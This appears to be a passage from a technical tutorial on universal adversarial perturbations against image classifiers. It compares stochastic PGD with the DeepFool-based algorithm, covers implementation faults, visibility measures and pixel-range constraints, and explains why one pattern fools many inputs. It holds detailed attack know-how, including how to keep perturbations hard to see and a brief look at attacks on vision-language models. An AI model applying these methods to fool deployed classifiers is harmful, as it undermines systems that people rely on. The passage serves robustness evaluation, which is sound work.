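Stochastic PGD keeps δ from one batch to the next and updates it once per batch. The second batch's gradient is computed with the first batch's step already applied, so it shows what further change would help. A batch of 250 images requires 250 image gradients, which are averaged to improve a single shared δ. Averaging matters as much as keeping δ between batches. If a program kept δ but gave each image its own gradient and its own copy of δ, it would be running 250 per-input attacks in parallel.

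### A realistic run

Liu and colleagues use 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, and train for 20 epochs in batches of 250. Each epoch has 40 batches, so δ is updated 800 times. They set ε to 10 and α to 1. A coordinate can therefore go from zero to the bound in ten steps and cross the full range in twenty, so even one epoch is long enough for it to reverse direction. Each of the 150,528 coordinates of δ moves at every update unless its gradient is zero or the bound stops it.

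The settings vary somewhat between groups. Zhang and colleagues use batches of 125, which doubles the number of updates to 1,600. On VGG-16, their run of stochastic PGD took just under 28 minutes, while three newer methods that build on the same loop took between 73 and 141 minutes.

It makes sense to pass through a smaller set of images more often. Shafahi and colleagues used 10 epochs for their larger sets, 40 for 1,000 or 2,000 images, and 100 for 500 images. Training on 500 images for 100 epochs requires as many image gradients as training on 5,000 images for 10 epochs. The extra passes make up for having fewer updates per epoch, but they can't supply the variety of a larger set.

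Shafahi and colleagues also list convergence guarantees as an advantage of stochastic gradient methods. These guarantees require a step size that decreases over time, so they do not cover the paper's ImageNet runs, which used the sign of the gradient and a fixed step of 1. With these settings, coordinates whose average gradient is close to zero will keep moving up and down by 1 until the run ends. For a deep network, even guaranteed convergence would lead only to a point where small changes no longer help, and a better pattern could exist elsewhere.

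### The earlier algorithm, built on DeepFool

The first algorithm for universal perturbations was slower because it solved a separate optimisation problem for each image. It used *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack designed to find the smallest change that alters one image's label.

DeepFool is easiest to follow for a classifier with two classes, whose label depends on whether a score f(x) = w · x + b is positive or negative. The border between the classes is then flat, and the shortest way to it is the perpendicular:

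r = −( f(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w

For example, if w is (3, 4) and the score is 10, then ‖w‖² is 25 and r is (−1.2, −1.6). This change has length 2 and brings the score to zero. In a neural network the border is curved, so DeepFool treats it as flat near the current point, takes the step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Multiplying the total change by 1.02 moves the image just across the border. With many classes, DeepFool also has to find the nearest border in each round, which requires a gradient for every rival class. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool took about 800 milliseconds per image, ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method.

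The universal algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wraps a loop around this calculation:

1. Start with a pattern of zero.
2. Take the next image and add the current pattern. If the label has already changed, go on to the following image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, and add it to the pattern.
4. Project the pattern back within the bound.
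5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling ratio on them, and stop once it exceeds a target.

The weakness is in the third step, which uses only one image at a time. The extra change for a photograph of a dog may undo the pattern's effect on the previous fifty photographs, and the calculation would not detect this. Stochastic PGD balances the effects on multiple images before each update. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) cites a related finding by Dai and Shu that the smallest change for each image is not the best one to add to a universal pattern. They instead chose changes that pointed in a similar direction to the previous one.

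The inner problem also minimises the l2 norm of the extra change, even when the outer bound is l-infinity. An l2-minimal change is large on a few pixels and small on many, so clipping is likely to remove the part that would have moved the image across the decision boundary. DeepFool has an l-infinity version, whose steps are multiples of a sign vector, but the published universal algorithm does not use it.

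Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to show that such patterns exist, and their algorithm stops when it finds one that is good enough. It does not search for the strongest pattern within the bound.

### How the two algorithms compare

The table adds running times and two smaller data sets to the ImageNet accuracies that Shafahi and colleagues measured. In every row, both algorithms made ten passes over 5,000 training images.

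| Data and network | ε | No attack | DeepFool-based | Stochastic PGD | Time, DeepFool-based | Time, stochastic PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-V1 | 10 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% | 9,856 s | 482 s |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 10 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 6,076 s | 953 s |
| CIFAR-10, WRN 32-10 | 8 | 95.2% | 20.0% | 13.9% | – | – |
| MNIST, LeNet | 76.5 | 99.3% | 24.9% | 5.7% | – | – |

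Stochastic PGD was about 20 times as fast on Inception-V1 and six times as fast on VGG-16. Its ten passes over the Inception-V1 images took less than half the time the older algorithm needed for one. The speedup comes partly from the simpler step and partly from the hardware, since a graphics processor can handle a batch of images in parallel, while the older algorithm has to process them one at a time.

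Comparing the algorithms after equal numbers of passes favours the slower one. Given equal time, stochastic PGD could have made about 200 passes on Inception-V1. On the other hand, Shafahi and colleagues used half as many images as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had, and proponents of a new method have little reason to tune the old one carefully. Two later groups reran both algorithms with 10,000 images and ε = 10. Their fooling ratios are below, next to those of the original paper.

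| Network | DeepFool-based, original paper | DeepFool-based, Liu and colleagues | DeepFool-based, Zhang and colleagues | Stochastic PGD, Liu and colleagues | Stochastic PGD, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 74.51% | 55.01% | 90.70% | 86.09% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 76.73% | 75.36% | 93.45% | 92.81% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.79% | 74.77% | 92.94% | 92.90% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 79.39% | 57.36% | 90.75% | 90.33% |

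Stochastic PGD is ahead in every row, even against the figures originally published for the older, DeepFool-based algorithm, where its smallest lead is about 6 percentage points. The size of the lead depends on which run of the older algorithm is used. For ResNet-152, the older algorithm's fooling ratio varies from 57% to 84%, while the two results for stochastic PGD differ by less than half a point. The stopping rule may explain part of this, because a low target lets the older algorithm stop with a weak pattern. Either way, a new method's 30-point lead over the older algorithm is hard to interpret without knowing how well the older algorithm was working.

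Between the two, several groups tried training a second neural network to generate universal patterns. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one such method, GAP, reached fooling ratios of 67.8% to 89.1% on five networks, while stochastic PGD reached 90.7% to 96.0%. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* also concludes that updating the pattern directly can outperform using a generator and avoids having to train one.

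### Other ways to use the gradient

Taking the sign is only one way to turn the averaged gradient into a step. Shafahi and colleagues compared four methods on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 95.2%, using 5,000 images, batches of 128, ε = 8 and a step size of 1. All four methods clip δ after each step.

| Optimiser | Step | Accuracy left on test images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | The gradient itself | 42.56% |
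| SGD with momentum | A running sum of past gradients | 13.08% |
| Adam | A running average of gradients, rescaled for each coordinate | 13.30% |
| PGD | The sign of the gradient | 13.79% |

Plain SGD (stochastic gradient descent) did far worse than the rest, probably because its steps were too small. In the four-pixel example, a raw gradient step with a factor of 1 moves pixel 1 by 0.25. After three steps the average gain is 0.6, compared with 8.5 for the sign step. A factor of 16 brings δ to (10, −10, 9.6, −4.8) and the gain to 7.9, so most of the difference disappears.

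The good result with momentum fits this explanation, because momentum also uses raw gradients. Momentum typically counts each older gradient 0.9 times as much as the next, so a steady gradient builds up to ten times its original size. Plain SGD might have caught up with a larger step size or more time. The experiment shows that plain SGD is hard to tune, which is a disadvantage because gradient sizes differ between models and an evaluator would have to search for a suitable step size each time. With sign steps, α is in pixel units, so the same value works for models whose gradients differ in size a thousandfold.

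Adam has a similar advantage. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When a coordinate's gradient is steady, this ratio is close to plus or minus 1 and Adam takes nearly the same step as PGD. When the gradient keeps changing sign, the ratio shrinks and Adam takes a smaller step, whereas PGD still moves the coordinate by the full α. Zhang and colleagues chose Adam because their method also alters the model's parameters for each batch, which makes the gradient less steady.

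The differences between momentum, Adam and PGD are too small to rank them. They span 0.7 percentage points, roughly the margin of error for 10,000 test images, and a different random order of the images could easily reverse them. None of the three lowered accuracy as far as possible, since the strongest universal attack in a later experiment in the same paper reduced the accuracy of a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network to 9.2%.

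The update can also combine momentum with the sign by taking the sign of the running sum. Liu and colleagues found that this raised the fooling ratio on all five of their ImageNet networks, by between 1.0 and 4.0 percentage points. It needs one extra array in memory and almost no extra time, so it is worth trying in any serious evaluation.

### Common faults

Most implementation mistakes weaken the attack, which makes the model look robust. These mistakes raise no error message, so the evaluator has to detect them from the results. The four-pixel example is a quick test because each mistake produces a different δ after three steps.

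| Program | δ after three steps | Average first-order gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (10, −10, 10, −10) | 8.5 |
| Reversed gradient sign | (−10, 10, −10, 10) | −8.5 |
| ε and α applied after normalising the input | (2.25, −2.25, 2.25, −2.25) | 1.9 |
| δ reset at each batch | (4, −4, 4, −4) | 3.4 |
| Step of 1 instead of 4 | (3, −3, 3, −3) | 2.6 |

If the sign of the step is reversed, the pattern helps the model. On a real network, the average loss falls below its value without the pattern, and accuracy stays the same or rises slightly. The usual cause is a standard library optimiser, which minimises whatever it receives, so the program has to pass it the negative of the loss. The sign can also go wrong when switching between untargeted and targeted attacks. As Mummadi and colleagues note, a targeted attack needs both the target label and a negative step. If a program changes the label but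 leaves the step positive, it drives images away from the target, and the model predicts the target label less often than before the attack.

If the program clips δ in normalised units, the largest pixel change on ImageNet is only about 2.2 on the 0 to 255 scale, instead of the intended 10. This error can be detected by saving an original image and its perturbed version, subtracting one from the other on that scale, and checking the largest difference.

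**Resetting the perturbation at each batch** is an easy mistake to make when adapting code from a per-input attack, where a fresh start for each batch is correct. With one step per batch and α set to 1, every non-zero entry of the final pattern is +1 or −1, however long the program runs. The fault is harder to see if the program takes many steps on each batch, because the entries can then reach the bound, but the pattern still depends only on the last batch. Mummadi and colleagues observe that a shared perturbation fits its own group of images more closely when the group is smaller. The fooling ratio should therefore be high on the last batch and clearly lower on the others.

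**A step size α that is too small** can keep δ from reaching the bound, because each coordinate can move at most α times the number of updates. With α = 0.01 and 800 updates, that is 8, so δ cannot reach a bound of 10 in any coordinate. More often, the bound is within reach but the run ends while the loss is still rising. If doubling the number of epochs makes the attack noticeably stronger, the first result overstated the model's robustness.

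A step size α of 2ε or more is also too large, because a single update then moves every coordinate to −ε or ε, wherever it was before. The pattern becomes ε times the sign of the last batch's gradient, and the updates from all earlier batches are lost. This is like a reset, except that the entries are at the full bound.

### Restarts and the variety of solutions

A correct program can return different patterns on different runs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm five times on GoogLeNet, changing only the order of the images. They compared the patterns by the normalised inner product, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for patterns at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. No pair exceeded 0.1. If every coordinate of two patterns is +10 or −10, a value of 0.1 means that they agree on 55% of the coordinates, compared with about 50% for two patterns with random signs.

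Those five patterns still share the same kind of texture. The inner product compares patterns pixel by pixel, so it can be close to zero for two copies of the same texture if one is shifted by a few pixels. A value of 0.1 is also well above the typical value for two independent random patterns with 150,528 coordinates, which is about 0.003. The patterns may therefore have more in common than the inner product suggests, although blocking one would not protect against the other four.

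The experiment used the DeepFool-based algorithm, which is especially sensitive to the order of the images because it updates the pattern one image at a time. Stochastic PGD averages over hundreds of images before each update, so its runs could well produce more similar patterns. Shafahi and colleagues remark only that changing the batch size sometimes slightly changes how a network's patterns look. For per-input perturbations, Mądry and colleagues found maxima nearly at right angles to each other with almost equal losses. If universal perturbations behave the same way, a restart will usually produce a different pattern of similar strength.

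Each restart should randomise the image order, the starting point or the choice of images, because a program that starts from zero and reads the same images in a fixed order will repeat the same run, apart from rounding differences. A run takes about half an hour on a network like VGG-16, so five restarts are practical. The evaluator can judge whether more runs are worthwhile from the spread of the fooling ratios, but not from the angles between the patterns.

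## Keeping the perturbation within its bound and hard to see

The projection at the end of each update limits the change in each colour value of each pixel to ε. It does not limit how many values change or how the changes are arranged, and both affect whether a person notices them.

### The bound in other units

A bound of ε = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 0.039 on the 0 to 1 scale, and it changes again when a program normalises the image. Subtracting a colour channel's mean does not change δ, because it shifts the original and perturbed images equally. Dividing by the channel's standard deviation, which is 0.229 for red on ImageNet, turns 0.039 into about 0.17. Green and blue have standard deviations of 0.224 and 0.225, so a program that clips δ in normalised units needs a slightly different limit for each channel.

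Papers often give the size of a change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀( 255² / mean squared change )

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every colour value changes by the full ε, the mean squared change is ε² and the PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(255/ε).

| ε | On the 0 to 1 scale | After division by 0.229 | PSNR if every value moves by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
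| 4 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.14 | 30.1 dB |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.17 | 28.1 dB |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.27 | 24.0 dB |

The last column gives the lowest PSNR that any perturbation within the bound can produce. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a PSNR 4.8 dB higher. Halving ε raises the minimum by 6 dB.

### Why patterns with the same bound differ in visibility

PSNR ignores where the changes are. Suppose two patterns are added to a plain grey picture, each brightening half of the pixels by 10 and darkening the other half by 10. In one, the brighter and darker pixels are placed at random. In the other, the left side is brighter and the right side is darker. Both patterns have an l-infinity norm of 10 and give a PSNR of 28.1 dB. From a distance at which the eye blends blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the typical change in the random pattern shrinks to 10/8, or 1.25, because most of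 the brightening and darkening cancels. The two-sided pattern keeps its full strength, with a visible edge down the middle. Stripes and repeated shapes also remain visible after blending if they are wide enough, and they are easy to pick out because they are regular.

PGD tends to produce structured patterns. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues saw checkerboards and clear geometric shapes in the patterns from PGD and Adam, while plain SGD gave a noisier pattern.

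Visibility also depends on the image. A change of 10 is hard to see in foliage or gravel, where neighbouring pixels already differ by far more, but it may be the only visible texture on a clear sky or a bare wall. A per-input attack can put its largest changes in textured areas, whereas an attacker has to fix a universal perturbation before knowing where the smooth areas will be.

Adding the same pattern to every image also lets someone recover it by averaging the perturbed images. Colour values in ImageNet photographs have a standard deviation of about 57 on the 0 to 255 scale. Averaging 1,000 unrelated photographs reduces the variation from their content to about 1.8 per pixel, so a shared pattern of ±10 stands out clearly.

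Universal perturbations also usually need a larger ε than per-input ones. In the four-pixel example, the gain is proportional to ε, so the shared pattern would need ε = 14.7 to match the gain from separate perturbations at ε = 10. The difference is greater on ImageNet, where the usual bounds of 2 for per-input attacks and 10 for universal ones give minimum PSNRs of 42.1 dB and 28.1 dB.

### Perceptual measures

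Two common measures are designed to match human judgement more closely than PSNR does. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations at each layer and position. It combines the differences using weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted images looks more like the original. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses a network's activations, but it compares summary statistics of each feature across the whole image, so it penalises a change in the kind of texture more than a slight rearrangement of the same texture. Both measures are zero for identical images and rise as the images diverge.

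Neither LPIPS nor DISTS has a fixed value at which a change becomes visible, so they are mainly useful for comparing perturbations on the same pictures. Both are computed from neural network activations, which adversarial patterns are designed to disturb, so they may register a change that people barely see. It therefore makes sense to report PSNR as well.

### Visibility and effect in a study of image protection

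The most direct evidence on the trade-off between visibility and effect comes from a defensive use of universal perturbations. A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. It can also edit an existing photograph, which makes it useful for forgery. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) computed a single pattern that people could add to any picture before publishing it, so that later edits would fail.

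Lee and colleagues used the PGD loop with a different loss. In a diffusion model, the cross-attention layers link the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. One part of the loss pulls the output of these layers towards the output for a computer-generated picture of a chosen target, such as a tiger, and another pushes it away from the output for the unprotected photograph. They trained the perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 20 epochs, with 10,000 captioned images, a step size of 1 and ε = 10. They had the model edit 500 generated pictures of ten subjects, with two prompts per subject and ten random seeds. For comparison, they ran three existing methods that compute a separate perturbation for each picture, with 100 steps and ε = 16.

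In the table below, PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS compare each protected picture with its original. The last column measures the effect as the CLIP similarity between the original picture and the edited version. A lower value means that the edit kept less of the original.

| Perturbation | ε | PSNR | LPIPS | DISTS | Similarity of edit to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.744 |
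| Universal | 8 | 31.37 dB | 0.306 | 0.157 | 0.681 |
| Universal | 10 | 29.41 dB | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.673 |
| Universal | 16 | 25.29 dB | 0.463 | 0.246 | 0.658 |
| Per-picture, Semantic Attack | 16 | 30.82 dB | 0.301 | 0.164 | 0.705 |
| Per-picture, Diffusion Attack | 16 | 27.78 dB | 0.428 | 0.243 | 0.662 |
| Per-picture, Encoder Attack | 16 | 28.67 dB | 0.471 | 0.311 | 0.677 |

Raising ε from 8 to 16 roughly quadruples the mean squared change, but the drop in similarity grows only from 0.063 to 0.086, so ε = 8 already gives most of the protection. Lee and colleagues judged from example pictures that edits lost most of their connection with the original from about ε = 4. Even unrelated pictures have a CLIP similarity above zero, so it is hard to say how much protection a drop of 0.06 represents in practice.

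The PSNR of the universal pattern is only about 1.3 dB above the minimum for its bound, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 87% of ε. By the same calculation, the root-mean-square change for Semantic Attack is 7.3, less than half of its bound of 16. So at ε = 16 the universal pattern alters the picture much more than any of the per-picture methods do, even though all four stay within the same bound.

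FastProtect is an even clearer case. It uses a trained network to produce a perturbation for each picture and scales that perturbation using LPIPS. Lee and colleagues gave it a bound of 22, yet its PSNR was higher than that of the universal pattern at ε = 10 (30.35 against 29.41 dB). The LPIPS values were almost equal, and the universal pattern scored better on DISTS.

At ε = 8 the universal pattern reduced the similarity more than Semantic Attack did at ε = 16, and it was about as visible by all three measures. The proof that a shared perturbation cannot beat separate ones still holds, because it compares the best possible perturbations for one loss, and here the losses differ. Optimising the loss of Lee and colleagues for each picture separately should give a result at least as strong as the universal pattern at the same ε.

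### What people notice

At ε = 10, a colour value can change by up to 3.9% of the full scale. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), people can often only just perceive a distortion of 4%, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "quasi-imperceptible".

Lee and colleagues tested how visible a universal pattern is to people. They showed 20 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk 20 pictures, half of them paintings and cartoons and half photographs of busy scenes. Each picture appeared in several perturbed versions, and the participants marked the ones with the most conspicuous artefacts. They marked the universal pattern in 38% of cases at ε = 10 and in 47% at ε = 16, compared with 27% for Semantic Attack and 44% for Diffusion Attack. PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS all rank these four in the same order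 as the participants did, which gives some support for using them. With so few participants, the difference between 44% and 47% may be due to chance. The participants were also comparing perturbed versions with each other, so the percentages do not measure how often someone who sees a single picture would suspect anything.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) comes closer to that question, although it deals with per-input perturbations aimed at vision-language models. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one. They recognised 42% of the perturbed images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. They also mistook more clean images for perturbed ones at ε = 8 than at ε = 16. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because if participants had also flagged 27% of the clean images at ε =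 8, their answers would have been no better than guesses.

In a second experiment, ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with ε = 16, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from the attack AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of the other two. Because participants had to pick half the images, these figures measure only relative visibility, but the spread shows how much visibility can vary at the same ε.

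Judgements of a given ε also vary. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people, using an image with ε = 8 in the instructions as the example of a highly perturbed image.

Perturbations with a large ε are not always conspicuous either. A recoloured jacket, for example, can look natural even though thousands of pixels have changed a great deal. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred an altered image to the original, where 0.5 means they could not tell the two apart. For an ordinary gradient attack, raising the bound to 0.34 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 87 out of 255, lowered this figure from 0.497 to 0.332. For attacks that changed an image's colours or textures, it stayed above 0.4 even though the perturbations had very large norms.

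### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 255

The perturbed image also has to be a valid image. This constraint depends on the picture, because a white pixel cannot become lighter and a black one cannot become darker. A program can enforce it by clipping the image, which means adding δ, cutting the sum to the range from 0 to 255, and leaving δ itself unchanged. Alternatively, it can project the pattern, which means cutting δ after each update to the changes that the current image allows:

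from max(−ε, −x) to min(ε, 255 − x)

The table follows one pixel position through five images, with ε = 10 and δ = +10 at that position.

| Value in the image | Changes the image allows | Value after adding δ and clipping the image |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −10 to 10 | 130 |
| 5 | −5 to 10 | 15 |
| 250 | −10 to 5 | 255 |
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| 255 | −10 to 0 | 255 |

If the program clips the image, δ stays at +10. It has its full effect on three of the images, half the effect on the fourth and none on the white pixel. Small changes in δ don't change the white pixel, so it contributes nothing to the gradient at that position, and the direction in which δ moves depends only on the other images.

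If the program projects the pattern, every image constrains δ. The white pixel requires δ to be at most zero and the black pixel requires it to be at least zero, so zero is the only value that works for all five images.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, turned this observation into a theorem. If an algorithm projects the pattern onto the range of each image in turn, and the pattern converges, then its limit lies in the intersection of all the ranges. Every pass uses each image once, and just after an image's turn the pattern lies within that image's range. The patterns at those moments approach the same limit, and because the range includes its end points, it must contain that limit. The same is true for every other image. Given enough photographs, almost every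 pixel position will be pure black in one and pure white in another, and the intersection shrinks to a pattern of zeros.

The condition that the pattern converges matters because PGD with a fixed step does not normally converge. Suppose that 5% of the images are white at some position and the program handles one image at a time. About 20 updates pass between such images, enough for steps of 1 to bring δ back up to 10. With batches of 250, however, practically every batch contains a white pixel at that position. If black pixels are as common there, a program that projects onto the range shared by the whole batch will set δ to zero at that position at every update.

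### Do existing algorithms have this problem?

Jin and colleagues say that existing algorithms in general project onto each image's range, citing Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues among others. But the pseudocode published by Shafahi and colleagues updates δ with the gradient and then projects it onto the norm ball, which is the same for every image. Shafahi and colleagues describe the DeepFool-based algorithm in the same way. The more recent algorithm of Lee and colleagues explicitly clips the perturbed image to the valid range before passing it to the model, and limits δ only to ±ε. The theorem does not apply to algorithms of this kind.

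Jin and colleagues first state the attacker's objective in a form that avoids the intersection problem, where δ may lie anywhere within ±ε and the clipping takes place inside the loss. The problem arises only in the update rule they give afterwards.

It is easy to clip a universal perturbation incorrectly in code. Programs for per-input attacks often clip the perturbed image and then recompute δ as the clipped image minus the original, which is correct when δ belongs to one image. In a universal attack, the same line restricts the shared δ to values that keep the most recent image within the valid pixel range. As a result, δ stays well inside its bound at many positions, and the model looks robust. A paper's code may contain this line even if its published pseudocode does not.

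### A fixed expected constraint

Jin and colleagues avoid the intersection by replacing the changing ranges with a fixed one. For each coordinate, they average the lower limits and the upper limits separately over all images, and they keep δ between the two averages. Suppose that at some position 5% of the images are black, 5% are white, and the rest have values between 10 and 245. The upper limit is 10 for 95% of the images and 0 for the white ones, so it averages 9.5. The lower limit likewise averages −9.5. The expected range is therefore −9.5 to 9.5, while the intersection contains only zero.

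A pattern within the expected range can still push some pixels of some images outside 0 to 255, and clipping then removes part of the change. Jin and colleagues prove that for a single coordinate the probability of losing at least ϱ is no more than

e^(−2ϱ²/ε²)

For ε = 10, this guarantee gives 61% for a loss of 5 and 14% for a loss of 10. Clipping can remove at most ε, so the guarantee is never better than 14% for any loss that can occur. In the example above, the true probability of losing a change of +9.5 completely is only 5%.

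The paper then states the same formula for the whole pattern, which cannot be right in general. If each value in a 224 by 224 colour image had an independent 5% chance of being white, practically every image would contain at least one white value, where the full 9.5 is lost, but the formula gives this a probability of at most 16%. The result for single coordinates is safer to rely on.

In the example, the expected range of ±9.5 is almost the same as the plain bound of ±10. The expected constraint therefore adds little to a program that limits δ to ±ε and clips the perturbed image. It helps programs that would otherwise project δ onto each image's range.

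### Added noise and the gap between seen and unseen inputs

Jin and colleagues combine the expected constraint with random noise and call the result SUAP (stochastic universal adversarial perturbation). Its update is

δ ← Π( δ + η∇L + √(2|η|/β) · W )

Here η is the step size, W is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and Π is the projection onto the expected range. A larger β means less noise. The step uses the gradient itself rather than its sign.

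The noise is meant to make the pattern depend less on individual images, which affects how well it works on new ones. Jin and colleagues define the transferability gap as the difference between the expected loss on the images used to compute δ and the expected loss on new images. They relate this gap to stability, which is how far the pattern moves when one of the N images is replaced and the algorithm is run again. The gap is at most the average of this distance, taken over the choice of image and the randomness of the data and the algorithm, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. If no single image has much influence on δ, then δ cannot depend on the peculiarities of the images used to compute it.

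The gap can be larger when the attacker uses a surrogate model with the same architecture as the target. The increase is at most a constant times the distance between the two models' parameters, which are treated as random outcomes of training.

A weak attack can also have a small gap. A pattern of zeros, for example, has no gap. Jin and colleagues make the same point about the intersection, where the pattern is very stable but has almost no effect.

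The limit on stability proved for SUAP has two main parts. One shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, and the other grows with the square root of that number until it reaches a ceiling. A rising upper limit does not mean that the gap itself rises, so this growth does not by itself justify stopping early. Two patterns within ±ε can differ by at most 2ε in each of n coordinates, so their l2 distance is at most 2ε√n. The ceiling corresponds to a distance of 4ε√n, which is twice that maximum, so for long runs the theorem adds nothing to the fact that both patterns lie within ±ε.

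Jin and colleagues report that the measured gap behaves as their analysis predicts and compares well with the gaps of earlier algorithms. The article's main text gives no fooling ratios for SUAP, so it does not show whether the method produces a stronger attack than stochastic PGD.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A pattern that starts at zero and moves in steps of 1 with ε = 10 contains only whole numbers, so rounding does not affect it. A random start, a fractional step size or added noise produces fractional values. Rounding these to the nearest whole number changes each by at most 0.5, which is minor at ε = 10 but would be half the bound for a per-input attack at ε = 1.

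Rounding can break the bound only if the bound is not a whole number on the 0 to 255 scale. For example, a bound of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale corresponds to 7.65, and a change of that size becomes 8 in the saved file.

Many programs convert pixel values to whole numbers by dropping the fraction, which makes the whole picture slightly darker. A pixel value of 100 becomes 109 with a change of +9.6 and 90 with a change of −9.2. A tiny numerical error can also turn a change of −10 into −11, because a result of 89.999999 instead of 90 becomes 89.

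The most damaging fault occurs when a program adds δ to values already stored as 8-bit numbers. Such numbers wrap around after 255, so 250 + 10 gives 4 and a nearly white pixel turns nearly black. The attack then seems stronger than it is, because the model is failing on dark specks far outside the bound. To catch all of these errors, an evaluator can save the perturbed images in a lossless format such as PNG, then compute the largest change and the fooling ratio from the reloaded copies.

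JPEG is unsuitable for this test because it alters pixel values more than rounding does. It also weakens the pattern. When Lee and colleagues compressed their protected pictures as JPEGs, the similarity between originals and edits rose from 0.673 to 0.698. Without protection it was 0.744, so compression removed about a third of the effect.

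## Why one perturbation can change the output for many inputs

PGD does not guarantee that a strong universal perturbation exists. If every image needed a different change, the gradients in a batch would largely cancel and the pattern would have little effect. Researchers have given two main explanations for why this does not happen, one based on the shape of the boundaries between classes and the other on what the pattern contains. Both are easier to follow after a simple case in which one pattern must work on many images.

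### A linear classifier with two classes

Suppose that a classifier gives each input the score f(x) = w · x + b and chooses the label by the sign of the score. Adding δ gives

f(x + δ) = f(x) + w · δ

In a linear model with weights w, adding a pattern δ to an input x shifts the score by w · δ. This shift does not depend on x, so the pattern moves every score by the same amount. Under an l-infinity bound of ε, the largest possible shift is ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), and the pattern δ = ε · sign(w) achieves it.

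If the shift is +5, an image with a score of −3 ends at 2 and changes its label. An image at −8 ends at −3 and keeps its label, and every image with a positive score stays positive. All the changed labels therefore move to the same class. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out that one pattern can fool such a classifier on only half of its inputs if the classes are balanced. Subtracting the pattern fools it on the other half.

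The effects of this aligned pattern add up, while those of random noise mostly cancel, as in the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. If all n weights have the same size, the aligned pattern shifts the score √n times as far as a pattern of random signs typically does, which is about 388 times as far for a 224 by 224 colour image. If the weights are instead normally distributed around zero, the ratio is about 310.

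In the linear case this explains universality completely, since the worst perturbation for one image is also the worst for every other image of its class. A deep network has no single w, and its gradient changes from image to image. A perturbation computed for one image fools far fewer of the others than a universal one does. The 50% limit is easier to explain, because it disappears with more classes. A pattern that moved every image to one of 1,000 equally common labels would change 99.9% of the predictions. The linear case does not explain why one direction works on images whose gradients differ.

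### Shared directions at the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for shared directions among the normals (perpendicular vectors) to CaffeNet's decision boundary near different images. For each validation image x, they used DeepFool to approximate r(x), the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This perturbation is normal to the boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation near x. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix.

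A singular value decomposition of this matrix shows how many directions are needed to approximate the normals well. It finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of all the columns together, then the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each direction's singular value measures how much it accounts for. For the linear classifier, all normals lie along one line, so only the first singular value is above zero. The singular values for CaffeNet fell quickly, whereas those for randomly drawn columns fall slowly, so a small number of directions captures much of the boundary's orientation around very different photographs.

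If these directions matter, even a random mixture of them should fool the network on more images than random noise does. The vectors used to test this had an l2 norm of 2,000 and no l-infinity bound, as did the random-noise control on the same network.

| Perturbation of CaffeNet, l2 norm 2,000 | Images fooled |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 10% |
| Random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors | nearly 38% |
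| Optimised universal perturbation | 85% |

The 38% comes from images not used in the decomposition. A perturbation with a norm of 2,000 changes each colour value by about 5 if it is spread evenly, but it could change some values by much more, so these figures do not apply directly to an l-infinity bound of ε = 10.

Restricting a random vector to the 100 directions helps because it increases the vector's typical component along any normal they contain. That component is the vector's length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. For a length of 2,000, it is about 5 in the full space and 200 in a 100-dimensional space that contains the normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to fool a typical image, which puts the boundary at a distance of roughly 50. A vector from the smaller space is therefore typically long enough to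 cross the boundary, but about half the time it points away from it. If each image had one flat boundary nearby, such vectors could fool at most about half of the images on average, and the 38% fooling rate is consistent with that.

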